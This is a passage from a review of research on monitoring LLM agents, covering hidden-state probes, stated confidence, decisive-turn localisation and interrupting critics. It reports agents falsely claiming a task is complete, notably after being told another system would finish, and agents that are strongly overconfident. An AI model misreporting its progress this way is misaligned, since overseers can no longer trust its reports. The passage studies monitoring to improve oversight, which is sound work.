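The text baseline's weakness depends partly on which model writes the customer's messages. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model in that role, the text baseline's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the detector's rose slightly. Text can also predict failure much better when a classifier is trained on labelled failures. Advani's simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.83 on new tau2-bench tasks, where none of five language-model judges exceeded 0.65.

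As with the tool-call probes, most alarms are false when failures are rare. If 5% of runs failed and the monitor flagged 10% of the successful ones, about a quarter of its alarms would be right. Naagarajan and Streif therefore suggest using the monitor to choose which runs a person should review.

### The turn at which the goal became unreachable

A monitor would be more useful if it also identified the turn where a run went wrong, but researchers first need to know which turn that was. In tau-bench, they can calculate it. Naagarajan and Streif applied the correct actions to a fresh database to get the target state. Then, for each turn of a failed run, they restored the database to its state after that turn, applied the correct actions and checked whether the result matched the target. The decisive turn is the first one after which the result no longer matches.

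Suppose a customer wants a later flight. The agent finds the reservation in turns 1 to 3, cancels it in turn 4 and apologizes in turn 5. Turn 4 is decisive because the agent could still produce the right records after turn 3 by making the correct change, but after turn 4 there is no reservation left to change.

Only 66 of the 596 failures (11.1%) had a decisive turn. The share was 36.4% in the airline domain and 2.3% in retail, where nearly all failures were omissions. It also varies between benchmarks, with 87.4% for GPT-4.1 in the telecom domain of tau2-bench and 7.6% for a coding agent. For the coding agent, the test was whether the standard repair would still make the program pass.

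An omission has no decisive turn, so Naagarajan and Streif labelled the turn at which the agent gave up. This is usually the last turn, which makes the task look easy. The table shows how often two methods identified the labelled turn.

| Agent and domain | Always name the last turn | Name the turn farthest from successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, airline | 88% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retail | 96% | 12% |
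| Llama-3.1-70B, airline | 67% | 31% |

The rule that doesn't use the content of the runs won every time, and it also beat GPT-4o. The methods may still have skill, since a sensible reader might look for the cause of a failure much earlier than the moment the agent gives up. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge about the labelling convention, its accuracy on the 8B airline runs rose from 41% to 85%. In a smaller set of runs, 38 failures had a decisive turn. The best position rule was right on 44% of them, about the same as random guessing (42.5%), which does well because these runs are short.

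On other data, some methods do better than rules that always name the same step. Who&When is a collection of failed runs by teams of agents, with the mistake marked in each run. On its automatically generated teams, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, and always naming the second is right about 26% of the time. RAFFLES, a method based on language-model judges, reached 51.6%. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), RAFFLES and several similar methods only analyze the log and never rerun the agent with the mistake corrected. *ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids disputed labels by replacing the agent's action at the chosen step and checking whether the outcome changes.

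Predicting an agent's first mistake is also different from predicting the decisive one. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs of coding, computer-use and science agents. Of the runs with a mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. The best of six frontier models found the first mistake in 26.8% of coding runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

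*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains a model only on successful runs to learn how the representations of successive steps normally develop. In a failed run, the steps that depart most from this pattern are flagged as suspected mistakes. Like the localizer of Naagarajan and Streif, this method assumes that a mistake looks unusual, which may not hold when an agent gives up in a routine way.

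### Runs that settle early

An agent may also fail because it settles on one reading of the evidence and stops looking for others. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of this by comparing several runs on the same question.

Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, ten times each. The agent could search, retrieve a document or finish. The similarity score for each question is the average cosine similarity between the runs' hidden states at the end of step 4, taken over all pairs of runs (45 pairs if all ten runs lasted that long). High similarity means the runs have reached nearly the same internal state.

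They then measured how much the runs differed in length by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by its mean. Two runs of 12 and 13 steps give 0.04, while runs of 5 and 25 steps give 0.67.

On HotpotQA, questions whose runs had more similar hidden states at step 4 also tended to have runs of more similar length. The correlation between similarity and variability in run length was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the differences in variability between questions. On 50 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, the correlation was −0.83 at step 3, which accounts for about 69%. Mehta and Datta found the HotpotQA result by searching 55 combinations of step and layer. It remained significant after a correction for the search, and it also appeared in two other models.

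The HotpotQA correlation was −0.57 on easy questions but −0.02 on hard ones, where a warning would matter most. Retrieval explains the correlation, since runs that retrieve the same documents have similar hidden states and tend to proceed in the same way. The similarity of the retrieved text correlated with variability at −0.63, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, hidden-state similarity added nothing significant.

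### Settled and right, or settled and wrong

An agent can consistently give the same wrong answer. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent usually got right with 21 that it usually got wrong while mostly giving the same answer. Average similarity was 0.903 for the first group and 0.932 for the second, and the difference wasn't significant. They conclude that the measure detects stability, not correctness.

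The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The groups depend on a strict match between the agent's answer and the reference, which put accuracy at 70%. In a later experiment on HotpotQA, a more lenient match put the standard agent's accuracy at 92%, with only four questions consistently wrong instead of about 20. Many of the "wrong" answers in the comparison may therefore have been right, in which case the two groups should look alike. The wrong group's runs also varied about twice as much in length, so it is doubtful that the agent had settled on those questions in the sense the measure is meant to capture.

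Mehta and Datta also trained a logistic regression on step-4 hidden states to predict which questions would have the most variable runs. With the questions split at the median, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.85 on Llama and 0.88 on Qwen-2.5-72B. On Llama, the similarity measures scored only 0.55 to 0.73, and the 0.85 came from a compressed copy of the hidden states whose main component largely separates easy questions from hard ones.

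An easier test, which leaves out the middle 60% of questions, shows how many runs the monitor needs.

| Runs per question | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.97 |

The interval for three runs is wide, 0.68 to 0.94, because the test includes only about 40 questions. A user would have to start at least three runs of every question to forecast how consistent they will be, and the forecast doesn't cover whether any of them will succeed. Mehta and Datta didn't test a monitor based on the overlap of the retrieved text, which had the stronger correlation and requires no access to the model. They suggest using the signal to decide where to use extra runs, but according to the abstract of the first version of *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, this helped only modestly on a harder benchmark, and a simpler method based on the outputs did as well.

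Similarity can also rise without the agent becoming more consistent. Adding a neutral instruction at step 3 raised average similarity from 0.922 to 0.979, but the runs became slightly more variable. An instruction to commit to a strategy reduced variability by 28% compared with the neutral instruction and by 15% compared with no instruction, though the 15% reduction was not statistically significant. Neither instruction improved accuracy.

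Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured when a single agent settles on a move, which comparing runs can't show. They used gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world, where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. At the median, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning and 523 tokens before the text stated a choice. Across all interruptions, the preferred move was one of the best available 77% of the time. So this agent, too, often settled early, and the settling alone didn't show whether the move was good.

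### Failures that a confidence probe misses in mathematics

A probe trained to predict correctness may predict some kinds of failure better than others. The most detailed evidence comes from mathematical reasoning without tools, so it applies to agents only by analogy. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, collected 144,000 attempts at hard problems from each of two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

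As Kaur and colleagues did with household agents, they restarted the model 8 or 16 times from each of many points along every wrong attempt to estimate its chance of success from there. They called a point unrecoverable if the success rate there and at every later point was at most 10%. In tau-bench, by contrast, a goal counts as reachable if the correct actions would still work, even if the agent would never take them.

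The probe was a small neural network that read the hidden states of all steps and estimated the chance that the answer was right. A miss is a wrong attempt that the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap: unrecoverable from the start | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Ruined partway: recoverable at first, then not | 71.4% | 81.5% |
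| Near miss: recoverable to the end | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The probe misses many failures of every type partly because most attempts are right. Only 17% of the 8B model's attempts were wrong, so a probe can be well calibrated overall and still give most wrong answers a high score. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using simple text features.

The reason the probe catches near misses more often is less clear. Subhnil and colleagues checked whether ruined attempts were longer, harder, or less promising from the start, or gave their answers in a different place. After they controlled for all of these, the gap between ruined attempts and near misses was still 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model, but only 3.7 for the 4B model. One possibility, which they did not test, is that a model finishes its argument as confidently after a wrong turn as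 it does when it is correct, whereas a near miss still shows signs of doubt.

The pattern also depends on how the probe was trained. A second probe, trained on the same hidden states to predict the success rates of the restarts, ranked ruined attempts as less likely to be right than near misses. The training target probably explains this order, since a near miss by definition still has some chance of success at its last point. The two probes differed in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. But it shows that the hidden states contain information that separates the types of failure, and that a probe trained only on right and wrong answers may not use it well.

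A trained probe was again no better than a guess based on position at finding the step that ruined an attempt. For the 4B model, a rule that always picks a step about 70% of the way through came within two steps of the right one 46.9% of the time. A probe trained to find that step came that close 46.3% of the time and didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs, although an average of five such probes beat it by 2.6 points under one training setting.

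Subhnil and colleagues also tried a version of the distance method, measuring how far each step lay from the steps of correct attempts at the same problem. Its AUROC for identifying the step that ruined an attempt was about 0.55, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for scoring later steps higher. An extraction error may have hurt both hidden-state methods, because the researchers often read the states earlier in the text than they had intended. They did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

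## What agents say about their chances and what their hidden states show

A probe should beat the agent's own stated confidence, which is easier to obtain. Ruan and colleagues did not test this, and most other studies of whole runs compared their probes with behaviour, text length or token probabilities. Two studies from August and September 2026 each covered one side of the comparison. One followed the stated confidence of web-research agents through long runs, and the other predicted the success of coding agents from their hidden states.

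### Stated confidence in web research

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters a search engine and a tool that opens and summarizes web pages. The agents answered 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are deliberately hard to find online; 289 from its Chinese counterpart; and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted every question eight times, with at most 80 tool calls per run. The agents got 32% of the answers right on BrowseComp, 50% on the Chinese version and 34% on Humanity's Last Exam.

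With each tool call, the agent wrote a confidence between 0 and 100. At 11 evenly spaced points in each run, Li and colleagues measured how well this confidence separated runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. They left out runs of fewer than 11 turns. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Success rate | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | Last turn |
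|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41% | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 39% | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

The average score over 15 combinations of model and benchmark was 0.85 at the last turn but only 0.60 halfway through the run, and it was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway score to 0.62. A classifier that combined stated confidence with token probabilities did no better than stated confidence alone. A live monitor could not take readings at these points anyway, because the length of a run isn't known in advance.

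Li and colleagues also computed four measures from the token probabilities of each turn, such as perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote. They tried six ways of combining the turns of a finished run, such as the average or the last value. With its best combination, each measure averaged an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.70 over the 15 settings, compared with 0.84 for last-turn confidence on the same runs. Only two of the 24 resulting scores, both from the same measure, ever beat last-turn confidence, and only for Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp.

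Comparing the answers from all eight runs came closer. On Humanity's Last Exam, one measure of this kind did better than stated confidence for both models tested (0.78 against 0.76, and 0.82 against 0.74). But it needs eight finished runs, so it cannot predict failure early.

The agents were also far too confident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but 31% of the runs succeeded. The calibration error was 0.463, equal to the gap between these figures, so the agents were overconfident at every level of confidence. By the last turn, average confidence had fallen to 65% and the error to 0.342, again equal to the gap.

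The 77% came from the main prompt, which asked how likely the next action was to find relevant information, not how likely the run was to succeed. Li and colleagues therefore tested one model with two other prompts that asked for the chance of reaching the correct final answer. The AUROC was again low early in the run and high at the end, so the wording doesn't explain the poor early forecasts, although it may explain some of the overconfidence.

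### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent drops its current line of search and starts another. Their example is a BrowseComp question whose answer is Francis L. Bartels, a headmaster from the 1940s to the 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Turn | Action | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
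| 1 | Search for headmasters who became ambassadors in the 1970s | 70% |
| 2 | Repeat the search in other words | 65% |
| 3 | Search for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Search for a Nobel laureate, a headmaster and an ambassador together | 55% |
| 5 | Open the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates among the school's former pupils | 90% |
| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

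The agent changed direction at turns 3 and 4. Its confidence figures of 70% and 65% were for a search it soon gave up, and its lowest, 55%, was for the search that led to the answer. A monitor that stopped the run when confidence fell below 60% would have ended it just before it succeeded.

Li and colleagues counted the switches by searching the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In 200 hand-labelled runs, almost every switch they detected was real, but they missed about a quarter of the real switches. They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on its Chinese version and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches.

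Confidence became more informative after the last switch, as it should if switching breaks the link between confidence and outcome. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five turns before that switch and had reached 0.3 to 0.5 five turns after it.

Hard questions could produce this pattern even if switching has no effect, because they cause both more switches and more failures. To control for difficulty, Li and colleagues grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how many of the eight attempts at each question succeeded.

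| Successful attempts | AUROC one turn before the last switch | AUROC five turns after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.567 | 0.766 |

Confidence improved in every group, so question difficulty alone does not explain the improvement. The groups are still coarser than a comparison among the eight attempts at each question, which the data would have allowed. The last switch also tends to come late, and five turns after it many agents will have found a candidate answer. Having an answer to assess may matter more than having stopped switching. Nobody can know during a run whether a switch will be the last one.

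Stated confidence was a better early signal for agents that work in a command line. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, its AUROC halfway through a run was 0.72 for GLM-4.7, 0.78 for Qwen3.5-122B and 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B. Only half of the runs contained a switch, with an average of 2.1 per run. Li and colleagues suggest that changing direction is harder in these tasks because commands leave lasting changes in files, whereas a web search leaves nothing behind. The tasks may also vary more in difficulty, which would raise any pooled score.

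### Restarting after low confidence

Li and colleagues also tested two ways of using an agent's stated confidence. AUQ, a method from another group, makes the agent plan again whenever its confidence drops below 80% during a run. BrowseConf-Neg lets the agent finish. If its final confidence is below 90%, the method restarts it with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong, allowing up to ten runs per question.

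They tried both methods with two models on all three benchmarks. In every case, restarting gave more correct answers than replanning for a similar number of turns, counting every reflection and retry. Accuracy kept rising with each extra run.

A 90% threshold applied at the last turn caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of its alarms were right. Applied halfway through the run, the same threshold caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of its alarms were right. Flagging every run would have been right almost as often, since 62% of all runs failed.

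The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of waiting, because the two methods also respond differently to an alarm. A fresh run may help more than a pause for reflection, regardless of timing. Li and colleagues also didn't compare BrowseConf-Neg with random restarts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the confidence signal and how much from extra attempts.

### Overconfidence in coding agents

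Strong models are overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three frontier models from early 2026 on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the coding agent's chance of success before, during and after its work. The second agent could read the code but not run it. In one version of the final review, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

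| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

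The estimates made before the run ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after it, although the reviewer had less information. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the reviewer gave a task in the web browser qutebrowser a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. After seeing the finished patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

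Confidence fell during 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs, but it fell about equally in successes and failures. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. The AUROC of its estimates fell from 0.62 to 0.52 over the same period.

Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but it lowered GPT's estimates almost equally for good and bad patches (by 0.11 and 0.12). A simple statistical correction of the original estimates had a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. This overconfidence is therefore easy to fix with some labelled runs, but the correction does not improve the weak ranking. The bug search lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for failed patches than for good ones, which may be a real improvement in ranking, but there are too few data to tell.

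These reviews of finished work had far lower AUROCs than the last-turn confidence of Li and colleagues' command-line agents (0.79 to 0.87). A likely reason is that the command-line agents had seen the output of their own commands, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read the patch.

### Search results and code output

The kind of feedback an agent gets may also change how confident it is when it is wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and with additional training in tool use. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table shows the average confidence on questions that all three versions answered wrongly, so lower is better.

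| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident in them when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to search returning noisy text that the model treats as support, while a program gives definite feedback. But they used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the type of question could also explain the difference. The experiment covers one small model, and even the best version was 87% confident in its wrong answers.

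### Reports of progress and completion

Many agent programs use the model's own reports to decide whether a run should continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested such reports in the telecom tasks of tau2-bench. They required the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still collecting information, ready to act, changed something but not finished, or finished. They determined the correct label by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the system and checking its state.

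Of the eleven models run on all the telecom tasks, four left the stage label out of about 90% or more of their messages. Among the models that used it, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labeled the stage correctly at least 90% of the time before they acted, only 6% to 12% of the time in the middle of a task, and 87% to 89% of the time once the task was complete. Most of the wrong labels in the middle named an earlier stage, and a minority, 10% to 18% in the models that were weakest there, marked the task complete too soon. The newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time at the end, because it kept reporting that work was unfinished.

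Changing the instructions can also change the reports while the task stays the same. In scripted conversations, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed for the last step and told the agent that another system would do that step. False claims of completion rose from 6% to 64%.

An agent's claim that it has completed a task can be useful, but the reliability of such claims differs between models. *CURA*, a 2026 paper on monitoring agents that operate computers, compares two agents on 361 tasks and reports that 80.7% of the stronger agent's claims of success were true, compared with 44.9% of the weaker agent's. The weaker agent reported failure 142 times, while the stronger agent never did, although it failed 71 tasks.

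### Training agents to give better estimates

Training can make stated confidence more useful. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, another collection of text games. At every turn, the agent stated its chance of completing the task and received the reward

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, it earns an average of 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.84 by stating 0.2, 0.75 by stating 0.5, and 0.35 by stating 0.9.

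Before training, the agent's stated confidence predicted outcomes at close to chance, with an AUROC on recorded runs of 0.517 in ALFWorld, 0.578 in TextWorld and 0.462 in WebShop. Token entropy did better in all three. Training raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850. But a predictor that used only the turn number and output length scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, so the trained confidence beat it only in WebShop.

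Hathidara also trained the agent while it played ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. Training raised AUROC on the first three turns from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, and lowered calibration error over the whole run from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the better calibration came from a drop in the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%, which is closer to the share of turns that belonged to successful runs. That share was only about 6%, because failed runs last longer.

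The agent attempted each task several times, so Hathidara could also compute within-task scores. Over the first three turns, the untrained agent scored 0.606 (interval 0.515 to 0.696) on 20 tasks with mixed outcomes, which suggests a weak signal about the particular attempt. Training did not significantly improve the within-task scores in ALFWorld, which ranged from 0.585 to 0.661, so the gain there came from ranking tasks better. In TextWorld, however, the within-task score rose by 0.265 at the first turn and by 0.070 over the first three. This gain disappeared when all turns were included.

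### Hidden states at every action

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, developed two methods for predicting success from hidden states instead. Three small coding models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters attempted 200 Bash command-line tasks, 1,014 SQL database questions and 971 Python problems, with at most ten turns per run.

Latent Trajectory Dynamics measures how much the hidden state changes during a run. It records the state at several points in each turn, such as after the reasoning, the command and the result. For each pair of consecutive states, it calculates the change in direction (1 minus their cosine similarity) and the distance between them divided by the first state's distance from zero. It also calculates the ratio of the straight-line distance between the first and last states to the total distance covered. If a state had only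 two numbers and moved from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and then to (0, 1), it would cover a distance of 2 and end 1.41 from its start, so the ratio would be 0.71. If it then returned to (1, 0), the ratio would be 0. A logistic regression predicts success from 28 such features.

The Action Representation Probe takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each command, averages these states over the run, and compresses the average to 64 numbers. A logistic regression then uses these numbers to predict whether the run succeeded. The probe skips the final "submit" command because otherwise it could learn to recognize how runs end.

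Mammen and colleagues compared both methods with two baselines that use only token probabilities. One is the average probability of all the tokens in the run, converted to a chance of success. The other, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), uses 48 features to summarize how the probabilities change over the run. The table gives the AUROC for each of the nine settings, with their unweighted average in the last row.

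| Model and tasks | Success rate | Average token probability | HTC | Change in hidden states | Probe on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
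| Qwen 7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |
| Average | | 0.554 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.761 |

The probe on actions had the best AUROC in eight of the nine settings, and the other internal method, which uses changes in the hidden states, had the best in the ninth. On average, though, the method based on changes was no better than HTC, and it beat HTC in only five of the nine settings. So the advantage comes from what the states contain at each command rather than from how much they change. The Bash results are the least certain, because with 200 tasks the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.05.

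The average token probability often had the lowest calibration error, for example 0.002 for DeepSeek on Python. But its AUROC there was only 0.520, so it must have given nearly every run a probability close to the 35.6% success rate, which is little help in choosing between runs.

The probe averages hidden states over all the commands in a run, so it classifies finished runs and doesn't predict failure in advance. Mammen and colleagues propose using it live, before each command executes, but they didn't test it on partial runs, and a probe trained on whole-run averages may not work on a single early state. Each model also attempted each task only once, so there are no repeated attempts to compare, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did to separate difficulty from failure. The hidden states may therefore mainly reflect which database questions are hard.

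### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have tested both a probe and stated confidence on the same agent runs. The closest, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (May 2026), used each signal to decide whether Qwen3-4B needed a tool. The probe reached 84.8% accuracy with 0.46 calls per task, while stated confidence reached 82.4% with 0.52 calls.

Studies have compared probes with verbalized confidence on single answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes beat verbalized confidence on factual questions. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Mahaut and colleagues that scored probes, verbalized confidence and token probability on the same items.

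The results of the two agent studies can't be combined using token probability as a shared baseline, because each study calculated it differently and the method greatly affects the results. Li and colleagues' token measures averaged 0.66 to 0.70 on finished runs, while the plain average used by Mammen and colleagues scored 0.55. Subramani and colleagues compared MICE with a third version of token probability, but on single calls.

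In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested methods for distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, using finished runs of five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the probability of the first action gave an AUROC of 0.23, and the average over all actions gave 0.73. Asking the model to assess its finished run was the best low-compute method in most settings, and comparing the run with three more attempts was often the best overall. No method worked reliably for every model and task. They did not test a probe.

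### What each signal costs and captures

| Signal | Access | Extra computation | Labelled runs | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens per turn, or one more model call | Only for calibration | Whether a finished answer looks right, but little about a search in progress |
| Token probability | Probabilities of the output | Almost none | Only for calibration | Hesitation over the next action, but not a confident mistake |
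| Repeated runs | Text only | One whole run per comparison | Only for calibration | Disagreement between finished attempts |
| Another model reading the run | Text only | One model call per check | None, or some for calibration | Visible symptoms such as repeated searches |
| Hidden-state probe | Weights, and software that exposes the hidden states | Almost none per check | Hundreds | Difficulty of the task, and sometimes the state of the attempt |

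Mammen and colleagues estimate that a probe needs fewer than 330,000 operations per check, which take under 0.05 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The larger burden is the labelled runs and special serving software that a probe requires. Stated confidence needs no preparation but adds text to every turn.

An agent can repeat a mistake without any change in its confidence or token probabilities. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes an agent looking for young cats in Seattle on a site whose location field already contained "Columbus, OH". The agent added its text to the field instead of replacing the existing text, and each attempt to correct this failed in the same way. Every action was well formed, so a risk score based on token probabilities, produced with HTC, never reached the alarm threshold. A monitor that counted repeated actions raised the alarm at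 turn 6, ten turns before the environment ended the run.

Li and colleagues found a similar advantage for visible behaviour in web research tasks. They had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for warning signs such as repeated failed searches.

| Part of the run completed | AUROC of the agent's confidence | AUROC of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.622 |
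| 50% | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| 90% | 0.701 | 0.767 |
| 100% | 0.933 | 0.806 |

The second model predicted failure better than the agent's own confidence did until the agent had finished, when the agent's confidence became much the better predictor. A monitor could use the second model during the run and the agent's confidence at the end, though this pattern comes from one agent on one benchmark. The second model's scores are pooled over questions, so it may also be detecting hard questions from the number of failed searches.

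## How good a forecast must be before stopping or correcting a run helps

A monitor can predict failure well and still lower an agent's success rate, because acting on an alarm sometimes ruins a run that was going well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured this by letting a trained critic interrupt agents mid-run.

### A critic that interrupts the agent

The critic is Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that Vasudev and colleagues fine-tuned on recorded runs. It uses the text of a run, not the agent's hidden states, to estimate the probability that the run will fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94, but that score pools steps from only 21 tasks, so part of it may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks.

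Three agents, built on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, attempted 100 HotpotQA questions, 30 tasks from GAIA (which tests general assistants on tasks that need tools and the web) and 202 ALFWorld chores. The critic's training data included no chores. Whenever the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system interrupted the agent, up to three times per run. One version undid the last action and let the agent try again, while the other kept the action and added a warning that the run might fail. Vasudev and colleagues ran each version with and without a calibration correction.

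| Tasks | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
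| ALFWorld | MiniMax | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

The critic never helped on HotpotQA or GAIA, and it lowered MiniMax's score by at least 25 percentage points on each. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed anyway. The evidence for that gain is weak because its p-value of 0.014 is above the 0.0125 threshold after correcting for testing four versions.

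### Rescued runs and ruined runs

Let p be the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that the critic rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d).

In one set of 100 HotpotQA runs, Qwen succeeded 58 times on its own. With the critic, 7 of the 42 failures became successes (r = 0.17) and 11 of the 58 successes became failures (d = 0.19). The success rate changed by 0.42 × 0.17 − 0.58 × 0.19 = −0.04, a net loss of four tasks. At these rates, the critic would help only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time on its own, and it failed 42% of the time.

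The critic's AUROC for this agent was 0.98, yet it used all three interruptions in 78 of the 100 tasks. Only 42 runs were going to fail, so at least 36 of the runs it interrupted three times would have succeeded without it. A high AUROC doesn't prevent a threshold from raising too many alarms. The agent's success rate was 57% without the critic and 51% with it, and other thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 gave at most 54%. Random interruptions at the critic's rate gave 49%, so most of the harm came from interrupting at all.

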